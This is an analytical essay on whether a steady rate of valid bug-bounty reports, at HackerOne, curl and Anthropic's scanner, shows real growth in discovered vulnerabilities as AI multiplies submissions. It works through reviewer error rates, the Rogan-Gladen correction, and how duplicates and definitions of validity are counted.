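# What a steady rate of valid findings shows when AI multiplies submissions

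## The claim that a steady valid-finding rate shows real discovery

A bug bounty is a standing offer by a company or software project to pay outsiders who find security flaws in its products and report them privately. Many organisations use a platform, a firm that hosts the offer, receives the reports and often checks them. HackerOne, one of the largest platforms, received 46,947 reports in March 2026, a monthly record and 76% more than a year earlier. In *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis*, Rice (2026), HackerOne's co-founder and chief technology officer, wrote that "roughly 25%" of reports were valid and exploitable, and that this share had held steady as reports increased. Under the heading "The Signal is Real", he concluded that the number of real flaws reaching defenders had grown in proportion to the number of reports.

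Journals and scientific conferences face a similar question. AI has made bug reports, manuscripts and mathematical proofs easy to write, and the people who run the review have to work out whether the extra submissions contain valid findings.

### Vulnerabilities, triage and peer review

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in the way someone has set it up, that lets an attacker do something the owner does not allow, such as reading another customer's records. People who think they have found one are often wrong. The behaviour may be intentional, or the flaw may be in code that no attacker can reach. Others report a flaw that someone has already reported. Before its engineers start repairs, a programme therefore sorts the reports, a step called triage, to remove duplicates, plain errors and reports about systems it does not cover. Someone then has to check whether the remaining claims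 are true. Elastic, a search-software company with a bounty programme on HackerOne, says this can mean setting up a whole environment to test a claim.

Triagers can close obvious junk quickly, but a plausible report can take a skilled person an hour to rule out, as Casey Ellis explains in *Needle problem?* (2026). Ellis helped build the triage queues at Bugcrowd, a rival platform, on the principle that triagers should never dismiss a real vulnerability by mistake. Triagers therefore gave every plausible report the benefit of the doubt, which worked while plausible but wrong reports were rare.

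Peer review is the research equivalent of triage. An editor at a journal or conference discards plainly unsuitable manuscripts, and a few researchers in the field read the rest and recommend acceptance, revision or rejection. These referees rarely repeat the experiments and mostly have to judge from the text, whereas a triager can often settle a claim by reproducing the fault.

In both settings a submission goes through a review pipeline, the steps from its arrival to a verdict and any action that follows. The pipeline's overseer, who may be a security chief, a journal editor, a laboratory's board or a regulator, seldom reads the submissions and sees monthly totals instead. The overseer wants to know whether more submissions mean more discoveries, because that affects whether to hire reviewers, set aside time for repairs or make submitting harder. Overseers can't tell this from the totals,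 so the natural second figure to ask for is the valid-finding rate, the share of submissions that reviewers judge valid.

HackerOne sells triage and validation, so it has a commercial interest in these figures. HackerOne (2026) published the same 76% and 25% in a press release of 21 April that launched a product called h1 Validation, and Rice's article ends by recommending it. A record number of submissions with a constant share of real flaws is close to the ideal market for such a product. Ellis, who knows the business from the inside, writes that platforms have "commercial optics on every stat". This commercial interest is a reason to examine the figures closely, though it doesn't make them false.

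Aggarwal and Singh, two of Rice's colleagues, drew the inference more bluntly in *Finding Fast, Fixing Slow*. They found that signal rates were "relatively consistent" over the twelve months to March 2026, and took this to mean that the added volume was a mixture of valid and invalid reports "rather than an influx of AI-generated noise".

### What the numbers give

Dividing 46,947 by the growth factor of 1.76 gives a total of about 26,700 for March 2025. Applying 25% to both months gives the figures below, rounded to the nearest hundred, so the last column can be off by a hundred.

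| | March 2025 | March 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 26,700 | 46,900 | 20,300 |
| Valid | 6,700 | 11,700 | 5,100 |
| Invalid | 20,000 | 35,200 | 15,200 |

Reviewers accepted about 5,100 more reports than a year before and rejected about 15,200 more. Aggarwal and Singh's contrast between a mixture and an influx of noise does not really hold, because a 25% valid rate means three invalid reports for every valid one, and an extra 15,000 invalid reports a month is an influx by any ordinary standard. The figures support the narrower claim that the added reports were on average no worse than the old ones.

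The quantity that matters for this claim is the marginal rate, the valid share among the added submissions alone. Let N₁ and N₂ be the numbers of submissions in the earlier and later month, and r₁ and r₂ the valid-finding rates. Then

marginal rate = (r₂N₂ − r₁N₁) / (N₂ − N₁)

The numerator is the increase in valid findings, and the denominator is the increase in submissions. If both rates equal r exactly, the numerator becomes r(N₂ − N₁), the factor N₂ − N₁ cancels, and the marginal rate is r. So if both rates are exactly 25%, 25% of the added submissions were valid.

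But Rice wrote "roughly", so the rate may have changed somewhat. If it fell from 26% to 24%, which most people would still describe as holding at about 25%, valid findings rose by about 4,300 and the marginal rate was near 21%. If it rose from 24% to 26%, the marginal rate was near 29%. A fall from 27% to 23%, which is perhaps too large a change for "roughly" to cover, would put the marginal rate near 18%.

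The formula can also take a shape that makes the effect of rounding easier to see. Write g for the growth in submissions as a fraction, here 0.76:

marginal rate = r₂ + (r₂ − r₁) / g

The valid rate among the added submissions differs from the new overall rate by the change in the overall rate divided by the growth in submissions. A small change therefore hardly matters when submissions have multiplied tenfold. When they have grown by only 10%, a fall from 26% to 24% means that just 4% of the added submissions were valid, and an overseer looking at two rounded percentages would not notice. HackerOne's 76% growth is large enough that a steady rate is some evidence about the added submissions, but it is still worth asking for the rates to one decimal place.

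In *Navigating the AI Wave*, Lee (2026), HackerOne's head of operations, dates the start of AI-driven volume to February 2026 and labels January a "human-only" era. The label can't be literally right, since 67% of researchers surveyed for HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) already used AI or automation tools. Still, if the surge began in February, most of the twelve months to March 2026, over which the rate held steady, came before it. Comparing March with January would reveal more about AI's effect than comparing it with the previous March.

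### The opposite reading

A sceptic might look at the same flood and suppose that nearly all of the growth is junk. The arithmetic is unkind to this view too. If none of the 20,300 added submissions had been valid, reviewers in March 2026 would have accepted the same 6,700 or so as a year before, now out of 46,947, and the rate would have dropped to about 14%. Had one in ten of the added submissions been valid, it would have dropped to between 18% and 19%. No reasonable rounding turns either figure into 25%. So if the verdicts are right, and the older kind of submission kept arriving at its older quality, the growth contained real findings in the thousands. (The most enthusiastic reading fails by the same test, because if every added submission had been valid the rate would have risen to about 57%.)

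The sceptic has a point about workload. Ellis estimates that signal and noise have both grown roughly tenfold, and sees the problem in the widening gap between them. In HackerOne's figures, the excess of invalid over valid reports rose from about 13,300 a month to about 23,500 while the valid rate stayed the same. Ellis also cites a conference talk by Joe Miller, who said that submissions to Microsoft had risen tenfold, to around 10,000 a month, while the share with "nothing to fix" had fallen from a peak of 42% to 24%. The rate clearly improved, but about 2,400 reports a month still have nothing to fix, and each takes an engineer at least an hour.

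### Checks from outside the rate

The best support for HackerOne's conclusion comes from a single small project, curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, complained repeatedly in 2025 about worthless AI-written reports. The project closed its bounty on 1 February 2026, and in March it went back to using HackerOne to handle reports. By April, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), reports were arriving at about double the 2025 pace, which was itself more than double that of earlier years. Nearly all showed signs of AI help, and maintainers were confirming 15–16% as vulnerabilities, at or slightly above the 2024 level.

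The people who judge curl's reports know the code and have to fix whatever they confirm, and Stenberg expected to publish close to 50 curl vulnerabilities over the year. This is stronger evidence of real discovery than a platform-wide average. But curl's rate of valid findings wasn't quite steady. Junk reports lowered it in 2025, and it recovered after the project changed how it took reports, so better tools may not explain all of the recovery. In Stenberg's informal poll, maintainers of more than two dozen other projects reported the same trend.

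Elastic's programme used to receive between 600 and 850 reports a year. In the first half of 2026, the number rose sharply and the signal-to-noise ratio fell. This is compatible with a steady 25% valid-finding rate across the platform, because an average over many programmes can stay the same while some of them get worse.

HackerOne's annual totals are a rougher check, and they fit less well. The 2025 report counted 84,900 valid reports from July 2024 to June 2025, or about 7,075 a month, which agrees with the 6,700 calculated above for March 2025. For the next twelve months, HackerOne's *Security Research Report* (2026) counted 92,194, only about 9% more. If each month from March to June 2026 brought the 11,700 valid findings that a 25% rate implies for March, those four months would account for about 46,900 of the total. That would leave about 5,700 a month for the other eight, a fifth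 below the previous year's average. Such a drop would be odd while submissions were growing. Submissions don't appear to have fallen after March either, since Lee's growth figures put the second quarter of 2026 almost 90% above the third quarter of 2025.

A more likely explanation is that many of the spring's reports were still waiting for a verdict when the company did its annual count, or that the annual report uses "valid" in a stricter sense than Rice did. Either would matter for the 25%.

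Payouts are a useful cross-check because a favourable verdict does not by itself cost the programme money. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, told Zorz (2026), in the interview *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*, that payouts to researchers rose 26% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, and faster in the third quarter. So programmes were paying for more findings, or paying more for each. The rise is well short of 76%, but the half-year includes January, payment can come later than the verdict, and Sprague also expects routine findings to earn less. The payouts are consistent with real growth in valid findings but do not establish how large it was.

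HackerOne's latest claim is that its signal-to-noise ratio is improving, not just holding steady. Lee reported this in November without giving a figure for the ratio, and said that third-quarter submissions were up 130% from a year earlier. By then HackerOne had begun to require proof of identity for bounty submissions and to close some reports automatically, so the autumn rate comes from a different process than the 25% in March.

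### What the inference takes for granted

Reviewers judged about 25% of submissions valid both times. Concluding from this that some 5,100 more real vulnerabilities are found each month requires five premises, none of which can be confirmed from the rate alone.

1. The verdicts are accurate. The formula works on what reviewers accepted. If they let some invalid reports through and reject some real ones, the accepted share can sit at 25% while the base rate, the share that is truly valid whatever anyone decides, moves underneath it.

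2. "Valid" has a fixed definition. Rice wrote of "valid, exploitable" vulnerabilities, and the press release of findings "confirmed exploitable". At curl the 15–16% leaves out reports of genuine bugs with no security consequence, and the share of those went up considerably. A project that counted them as valid would get a higher rate and a different trend from the same pile of reports.

3. The counting is complete. HackerOne announced its March figures three weeks after the month ended. A report still in the queue is neither valid nor invalid, and if the 25% covers only reports with a verdict, extending it to all 46,947 is a guess about the ones nobody has finished reading.

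4. The mix of submitters is comparable. The marginal rate treats last year's 26,700 submissions as though they had come in again unchanged, with the new ones stacked on top. Suppose instead that the established researchers took up AI and raised their own valid share from 25% to 40%, while sending as many reports as before. They would then supply about 10,700 of the 11,700 valid findings, and only about 5% of everyone else's reports would be valid. The overall rate would still be 25%.

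5. Nobody has set the share in advance. A conference that accepts the best quarter of its manuscripts will report 25% whatever authors send it. Bug bounties have no official quota of this kind, though a fixed budget for rewards, or a fixed number of hours for checking claims, could act like one.

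## Base rates and reviewer errors behind the rate

How much reviewer errors distort the valid-finding rate depends on how often reviewers reject real findings, how often they accept false ones, and what share of submissions is actually valid. Epidemiologists worked through the same problem decades ago, because they often estimate how common a disease is using a test that is sometimes wrong.

### How errors enter the rate

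The calculation needs the base rate of truly valid submissions, p, and two measures of reviewers' accuracy. Sensitivity, Se, is the share of truly valid submissions that reviewers accept. Specificity, Sp, is the share of truly invalid submissions that reviewers reject. A lenient reviewer tends to have high sensitivity and low specificity, and a harsh one the reverse.

Suppose N submissions arrive. Then pN of them are valid, and reviewers accept a share Se of these, which makes pN·Se correct acceptances. The other (1 − p)N are invalid. Reviewers reject a share Sp of those and wrongly accept the rest, which makes (1 − p)N(1 − Sp) false acceptances. Adding the correct and false acceptances and dividing by N gives the measured rate:

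r = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

Precision is the share of accepted submissions that are truly valid, so it is the correct acceptances divided by all acceptances:

precision = p·Se / r

Precision can be far lower than the reviewers' accuracy suggests. *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) gives the textbook case of 1,000 people, 1% of whom have a disease, and a test that is right 95% of the time for sick and healthy people alike. On average, the test catches 9.5 of the 10 sick people but also flags 49.5 of the 990 healthy ones, so only 16% of the positive results are correct.

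An overseer normally sees only r in these formulas. One equation can't determine three unknowns, which Gelman and Carpenter describe as "not jointly identified" by the number of positives. Every row below produces a valid-finding rate of 24.75%.

| Base rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | any | 75.25% | 0% |
| 15% | 80% | 85% | 48% |
| 24.75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
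| 25% | 90% | 97% | 91% |
| 40% | 60% | 98.75% | 97% |

Collecting more submissions does not help determine which of these rows is correct, even though a rate calculated from 46,947 reports estimates r very precisely.

The measured rate is a weighted average of Se and 1 − Sp, so it has to lie between them. If reviewers are likelier to accept a valid submission than an invalid one, a measured rate of 25% means that their sensitivity is at least 25% and their specificity at least 75%. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, use limits of this kind to discard impossible combinations. These limits don't narrow the plausible values much, because a reviewer who only just met them would be too inaccurate to hire.

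### Two years with the same rate

In a hypothetical programme, submissions grow by 76% in a year, as HackerOne's did. In the second year, a smaller share of submissions is valid, and reviewers are worse at both accepting valid submissions and rejecting invalid ones.

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 10,000 | 17,600 |
| Base rate | 25% | 15% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 80% |
| Specificity | 97% | 85% |
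| Truly valid submissions | 2,500 | 2,640 |
| Valid and accepted | 2,250 | 2,112 |
| Valid but rejected | 250 | 528 |
| Invalid but accepted | 225 | 2,244 |
| All accepted | 2,475 | 4,356 |
| Valid-finding rate | 24.75% | 24.75% |
| Precision | 91% | 48% |

Accepted findings rose from 2,475 to 4,356 at an unchanged rate, but the programme accepted fewer real findings than the year before (2,112 against 2,250) and rejected more than twice as many real ones. False acceptances rose tenfold and now make up just over half of what the engineers receive. The overseer, looking at the total and the rate, wrongly concludes that the programme is discovering 76% more.

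The two rates are exactly equal, so reporting another decimal place would not reveal a difference hidden by rounding. The marginal rate is also misleading. Calculated from the reviewers' verdicts, it is 24.75% among the 7,600 added submissions, but the number of truly valid submissions rose by only 140, so the true marginal rate is 1.8%.

In year one the reviewers were not especially accurate, but the valid-finding rate was close to the base rate because their errors nearly cancelled. They missed 250 valid submissions and accepted 225 invalid ones. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports a real case in which an AI judge checked whether titles that language models had recommended were in a catalogue. The judge made 8 false acceptances and 16 false rejections, but these errors moved the overall rate by only four percentage points.

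Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out where the errors cancel exactly. The base rate at that point is

(1 − Sp) / ((1 − Se) + (1 − Sp))

Reviewer errors cancel out at one particular base rate, where the measured rate of valid findings equals the true rate. If the true base rate is below that point, the measured rate is too high, and if it is above, the measured rate is too low. With the error rates of year one, the point is 23%, close to the true base rate of 25%. With those of year two, it is 43%, far above the true base rate of 15%, so the measured rate is much too high.

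It is fair to object that these numbers are rigged, and they are. Rearranging the formula shows how much rigging it takes:

r = (1 − Sp) + p(Se + Sp − 1)

If reviewers' error rates stay the same, the valid-finding rate r changes only when the base rate p changes. With year one's error rates, a fall in the base rate from 25% to 15% would have cut r to about 16%, a noticeable drop. For r to hold steady, reviewers would have had to get worse at the same time, by about enough to offset the fall. With a base rate of 15% and a sensitivity of 80%, r stays between 23% and 27% only if specificity is between about 82% and 87%.

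Some of this coincidence has a common cause. Ding, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment*, observe that clear writing used to go with careful analysis, so triagers could treat it as a sign of care, and that AI has made this sign less reliable. A wave of fluent but wrong reports would lower the base rate and the specificity together, and so might the extra workload. But the two effects may not be the same size. A steady rate is therefore some evidence of a steady base rate only if there is reason to think that reviewers' error rates didn't change.

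### Correcting the rate for known errors

An overseer who knows the error rates can work backwards. Subtracting 1 − Sp from both sides of the rearranged formula and dividing by Se + Sp − 1 gives

p = (r + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). In the abstract, they call the frequency of positive tests "a bad estimate" of how common a disease is. The correction recovers both base rates, giving 0.2175 / 0.87 = 25% for year one and 0.0975 / 0.65 = 15% for year two.

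Each year has its own error rates. If the overseer measured them carefully in year one and reused them in year two, the correction would return 25% again, implying 4,400 valid submissions when there were 2,640. Lee and colleagues show that reuse is safe when verdicts depend only on whether a submission is truly valid, because then a change in the mix of valid and invalid submissions doesn't change the error rates. That condition fails if the new invalid submissions are harder to spot than the old ones.

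Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that reusing error rates can make a comparison less accurate. Two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions from a standard test, and a third model, Mistral Large, marked the answers. Gemma's true score was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's, but the raw marks put it about 13 points behind. Correcting both scores with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, because the judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler finds that this bias grows as Se + Sp − 1 shrinks, since the correction formula divides by it.

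The correction also depends heavily on specificity when few submissions are valid. Ding and colleagues put the valid share of reports to curl at around 5% in mid-2025. The next table compares measured rates of 5% and 25%, assuming 90% sensitivity.

| Specificity | Base rate if r = 25% | Precision if r = 25% | Base rate if r = 5% | Precision if r = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 27.8% | 100% | 5.6% | 100% |
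| 99% | 27.0% | 97% | 4.5% | 81% |
| 97% | 25.3% | 91% | 2.3% | 41% |
| 95% | 23.5% | 85% | 0% | 0% |

At a measured rate of 25%, whether reviewers' specificity is 100% or 95% makes little difference to the share of accepted reports that are real. At a measured rate of 5%, all the accepted reports are real if specificity is 100%, and none are if it is 95%. This is because nearly all the submissions are invalid, so even a small error rate among them produces as many acceptances as the few valid ones do.

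A similar pattern appears in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. The study used an AI judge with 87.1% sensitivity and 96.8% specificity to decide whether two review comments made the same criticism. After correction for these error rates, a measured match rate of 20% stays at 20%, while one of 5% falls to 2.1%.

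Specificity is hard to estimate precisely enough to correct a rate. In an East African survey that Edwards and colleagues discuss, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. An earlier check of the test had covered only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive, so its estimated specificity was 31/32. Corrected for this, the 5.3% becomes 2.4%. With no false positives in the earlier check, the corrected figure would have been 5.7%, and with two it would have been about −1%.

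A larger survey had the same problem in April 2020, when researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for coronavirus antibodies. Fifty were positive, or 1.5%. The test had given 2 false positives in 401 samples known to be negative, a rate of about 0.5%. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (Toulis, 2020) points out that a false-positive rate of 1.5% would produce about 50 positives even if nobody were infected, and that 401 samples are too few to rule out that rate. Gelman and Carpenter's analysis gave a range of 0 to 1.8% for the infected share. The original researchers had reported 2.5% to 4.2% after adjusting for who had taken part.

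The formula gives impossible answers when the error rates don't fit the data. If r is below 1 − Sp, the estimated base rate is negative, and if r is above Se, it exceeds 100% (assuming that Se + Sp is above 1). In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, three of four corrected values for one catalogue were negative because the estimate of specificity was based on three examples. Impossible values like these reveal a problem, but a wrong specificity can also give a believable base rate with no sign of the error.

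If Se + Sp equals 1, the denominator is zero and the formula gives no answer. Such reviewers accept valid and invalid submissions at the same rate, so their acceptance rate would be the same even if every submission were invalid. When Se + Sp is only slightly above 1, a small error in any input can change the answer a lot.

Limits on error rates can still be useful when the exact rates can't be determined. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) uses such limits to derive a range for the number of people infected from early COVID-19 data. An overseer can do the same. Suppose specificity is known to be between 95% and 100%, and sensitivity between 70% and 95%. A measured rate of 24.75% then means a base rate between 22% and 35%. A measured rate of 5% means a base rate between 0 and 7%, so the overseer can't rule out zero.

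### When reviewers almost never accept a false finding

The two-year example depends on specificity falling to 85%. If reviewers reject every invalid submission, every accepted finding is real and r = p·Se. Because sensitivity can't exceed 100%, the base rate p is at least the valid-finding rate r. The number of real findings is therefore at least r times the number of submissions.

Specificity doesn't have to be perfect for this to work. Even if every one of N submissions were invalid, reviewers would wrongly accept only N(1 − Sp) of them on average. Subtracting that from the rN acceptances leaves

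real accepted findings ≥ N(r + Sp − 1)

The floor can be calculated without estimating sensitivity or the base rate. For HackerOne's 46,947 reports in March 2026, a 25% rate means about 11,700 acceptances. If triagers rejected 99% of invalid reports (a specificity of 99%), at least 11,300 of those acceptances were real. The floor falls to 9,400 at 95% specificity and 7,000 at 90%. A year earlier, reviewers had accepted about 6,700 reports in total, including any false ones. So real accepted findings grew if specificity in March 2026 was above roughly 89%, and they grew by at least 40% if it was 95%. This seems to me a good defence of HackerOne's conclusion, though a weaker one for programmes whose triagers give plausible reports the benefit of the doubt, since that habit raises sensitivity but lowers specificity.

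The best way to get specificity near 100% is to make the fault happen. A reproducer is a test case or program that triggers the reported fault, and a reviewer who runs one doesn't have to judge how convincing the report sounds. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Mozilla's early experiments, in which AI models only read the code, produced too many false positives to be practical. Mozilla's engineers later built a system in which a model has to write and run a test case for each suspected bug and can discard any that don't reproduce. Firefox's monthly security fixes rose from between 20 and 30 in 2025 to 423 in April 2026, a total that includes bugs Mozilla found by other means.

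When nearly every finding passes review, an overseer can rely on a much weaker check. Anthropic (2026), the AI company that makes the Claude models, has outside security firms reproduce flaws that its models find in open-source software. By 2 November 2026 the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings, confirming 6,009 (94.2%) and rejecting 367. Anthropic acknowledges that the firms may have misjudged some findings. But even if they caught only half of the false ones, at most about 734 of the 6,376 were false, and at least 88% were real.

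However, running a reproducer shows only that a fault occurs, while Rice's 25% referred to vulnerabilities that are valid and exploitable. Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits to find out whether an attacker could use a bug. It rates severity by symptoms, such as memory errors that an automatic checking tool reports, and assumes that any of these might be exploitable with enough effort. Its specificity may therefore be close to 100% for judging whether a memory error is real, but lower for judging whether an attacker can use it.

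Some flaws don't cause a crash. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, point to logic bugs, such as mistakes in user permissions, where a reviewer has to know what the application is supposed to allow to interpret the test result. The test set-up can also be wrong. When Mozilla's model tries to break out of the browser's sandbox, the restricted process that handles web pages, it is allowed to alter Firefox's code only if the altered code runs solely inside that process. Someone has to check that the model followed this rule. A reproducer also doesn't help a reviewer who doesn't run it, and Ding and colleagues cite research in which analysts frequently skipped verification when a finding "feels right".

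### What remains unknown about missed findings

When specificity is near 100% in both periods, a steady rate and a 76% rise in submissions show that real accepted findings rose by about 76%. They don't show how many valid submissions reviewers rejected. In the invented programme again, now with perfect specificity, the base rate is 25% and sensitivity is 99% in year one, and in year two they are 49.5% and 50%. The valid-finding rate is 24.75% in both years and every accepted finding is real, but the number of valid submissions that reviewers rejected rises from 25 to 4,356.

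This error doesn't weaken the claim that discovery has grown, because missed findings only add to the number of real ones. But it leaves the software's users exposed to flaws that someone has already found and reported. Precision is perfect in both years, so it doesn't reveal that the review process is failing.

The correction can't recover missed findings from the verdicts alone. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that screened the conversations of automated transaction agents for defects. The judge flagged nothing in one batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. With r at zero, the Rogan–Gladen formula returns zero or less at any sensitivity. Where the judge flagged something, its sensitivity of about 20% suggests roughly five real defects for every one it caught, if none of its flags were false. The study treats its corrected figures as rough orders of magnitude,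 partly because it measured sensitivity on types of defect rather than on individual conversation turns.

Checking a small sample of rejected submissions may not reveal the problem either. In the original two-year example, the number of valid submissions rejected more than doubled, from 250 to 528, but their share of all rejections rose only from 3.3% to 4.0%. An overseer who checked a hundred rejections each year would expect to find about three valid ones in the first year and four in the second, and would probably think little of the difference.

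## What counts as valid and which submissions are counted

Even reviewers who never made a mistake could report very different valid-finding rates for the same submissions, depending on which verdicts count as valid and which submissions count toward the total.

### One batch with two rates

On 5 November 2026, curl's maintainers received an email reporting 45 vulnerabilities. It came from OSS Scanner, a free service that uses Anthropic's models to search open-source code for security flaws. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page, enrolled projects get reports that no person has reviewed, so curl's maintainers had to check them.

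Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the maintainers confirmed five of the 45 as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as "just bugs", meaning real faults that don't amount to a vulnerability. Three were not bugs. The last had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. The valid share is therefore 11% if "valid" means a vulnerability, and 91% (41 of 45) if it means a real fault in the code.

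The definition of "valid" also changes how the batch compares with others. In April, curl was confirming 15–16% of ordinary reports as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg puts the usual "just a bug" share for 2026 at about 43%.

| Reports to curl | Confirmed vulnerabilities | All real faults |
|---|---|---|
| OSS Scanner batch, November 2026 | 11% | 91% |
| Ordinary reports, 2026 | 15–16% | about 59% |
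| 809 tool-generated issues, 2025 | – | about 15% |

The batch was worse than usual under the strict definition but much better under the loose one. Stenberg concludes that the reports were of high quality but labeled far too many things as vulnerabilities.

The last row comes from Stenberg (2025), in *Daniel's week, October 17, 2025*. That week, curl's maintainers finished reviewing 809 potential issues from two other AI tools, ZeroPath and Aisle. About 15%, or some 120, were real problems, which they fixed. This share counts every problem worth fixing, so the comparable figure is the 91%, not the 15–16% from the following April. Comparing the two 15% figures would wrongly suggest that nothing had changed in six months. Part of the rise from 15% to 91% probably comes from selection, since the 809 were only potential issues, while the 45 later findings were ones Anthropic was prepared to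 call vulnerabilities.

Different definitions also explain much of a dispute about Anthropic's own figures. Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. VulnCheck, a security firm, argues in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that curl's verdicts cast doubt on that rate. But Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive if the bug is real, even if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it because the affected code isn't normally reachable. By a similar standard, the curl batch's rate is 91%, close to 94.2%. The batch does count against reading 94.2% as the share of findings that a maintainer would treat as a security problem.

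### When the bar moves

While curl's maintainers were judging the batch, they were also becoming stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Stenberg says they now class more of the far-fetched cases as just bugs. Anthropic had rated 44 of the 45 findings low and one medium, and the maintainers downgraded the medium one, so nearly the whole batch was close to the threshold they were raising. Two more confirmations would have brought the rate from 11% to 15.6%, within the usual 15–16%. The gap is therefore poor evidence that the scanner's reports were worse than other people's.

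When a project redefines "vulnerability", the base rate changes although the reports don't, and reviewers can be perfectly accurate under both definitions. The formulas for reviewers' errors don't account for this, because they treat a submission's validity as a fixed fact that reviewers get right or wrong.

Suppose a project receives 1,000 reports in one year and confirms 160, or 16%. The next year it receives 2,000, of which 440 (22%) would have met the old standard. But the maintainers now apply a stricter standard, so they class 120 of those as just bugs and confirm the other 320, which is 16% again. An overseer who sees the steady rate concludes that findings have doubled, when by the first year's standard they have risen to 2.75 times as many.

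If the reports had not improved, 320 of the 2,000 would have met the old standard. A new standard that excluded the same proportion of those 320 would leave about 230 confirmed reports, and the rate would fall to about 12%. The overseer might blame the submissions for the decline, even though it came entirely from the change in definition.

Lowering the standard is more worrying, because it can hide a real decline. If only 10% of the 2,000 reports met the old standard, the project could still report 16% by accepting 120 minor findings it would once have rejected. Curl raised its standard, which makes its own rate look worse, and said so publicly.

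The exact threshold for validity matters more when many submissions fall close to it. Stenberg writes that AI tools tend to find "theoretical" problems that no user has ever run into, whereas users report problems they have had. A small change in the threshold could reclassify many theoretical findings but hardly any reports of a serious flaw.

Standards also differ between programmes. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares two HackerOne reports of clickjacking, an attack that tricks people into clicking on a page hidden inside another one. Both reports described the same missing protection and included similar demonstrations. Palo Alto Software fixed the problem and paid a reward, while Kubernetes closed its report without one because no sensitive action was at stake. Both decisions may be right for their respective sites. A platform-wide rate averages over these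 standards, so it can change when submissions shift from lenient programmes to strict ones, even if no programme changes its definition of a valid finding.

### Duplicates, informative reports and withdrawals

A HackerOne programme can close a report as resolved, informative, not applicable, duplicate or spam. "Informative" is the hardest to interpret. In Zheng and colleagues' list of rejection reasons, it covers false alarms and problems that reviewers couldn't reproduce, but also real problems that they considered too minor to act on or that were in systems outside the programme's scope. A programme that narrows its scope can therefore lower its valid-finding rate even if people keep sending the same reports.

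The share of valid reports also depends on which reports are counted. Zheng and colleagues gathered 9,942 publicly disclosed HackerOne reports, of which 8,542 (86%) were valid, whereas Rice gave a figure of roughly 25% for the same platform. The share is probably higher among disclosed reports because programmes and researchers have more to gain from publishing a vulnerability they fixed than an invalid claim.

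Duplicates are a bigger problem for drawing conclusions from a steady rate. Two people who report the same flaw have both found something real, but the second report gives the engineers nothing new to fix. Duplicates are likely to become more common as more people run similar models over the same code. Stenberg suspects that someone else would have found and reported the same problems if curl had not asked Anthropic for a scan.

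An overseer can count duplicates as valid, count them as invalid or leave them out of the total. In the invented programme below, every verdict is correct and submissions grow by 76%.

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 10,000 | 17,600 |
| First reports of real flaws | 2,500 | 3,000 |
| Duplicates of real flaws | 500 | 2,280 |
| Invalid submissions | 7,000 | 12,320 |
| Rate if duplicates count as valid | 30% | 30% |
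| Rate if duplicates are left out | 26% | 20% |
| Rate if duplicates count as invalid | 25% | 17% |

The rate holds steady only if duplicates count as valid. Under that rule, valid submissions rise by 76%, as the steady rate suggests, but the number of distinct flaws rises by only 20%. HackerOne's 25% rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts duplicates as valid.

Published figures follow different rules for duplicates. Anthropic includes bugs that someone had already reported in its true positive rate. *Copilot or Culprit* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a study of open-source bug reports, lists duplication among the reasons for rejecting a report. A duplicate could therefore raise Anthropic's rate and lower the study's.

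Anthropic also publishes a ledger of findings that it has reported or plans to report. According to VulnCheck, entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 in September 2026 to 1,670 in November, and withdrawn entries rose from 245 to 419. The true positive rate rose from 91.4% to 94.2% over the same two months, which VulnCheck finds odd. VulnCheck takes the duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the bugs first.

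Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) uses "duplicate" differently. A ledger entry gets that label if it turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. Bugs that outsiders had already reported are recorded separately. The true positive rate includes duplicates, so marking more of them doesn't lower it. But Anthropic stopped counting them in its totals of reported findings, and three of those totals were lower in November than in October. To an overseer tracking the totals, the programme would have appeared to lose findings it had already reported.

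The duplicate rate also depends on the denominator. Only findings in the ledger can be labeled duplicates, and duplicates make up about 23% of its 7,349 entries. VulnCheck gets 4.4% because it divides by all 37,966 of Anthropic's candidate findings.

Others sometimes find a flaw before Anthropic reports it. In an earlier post, VulnCheck noted several ledger entries that seemed to have been patched before Anthropic's report, and mentioned an OpenSSL flaw that Aisle had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. A duplicate finding like this is good evidence that the tool can find real flaws, but it gives defenders no new information.

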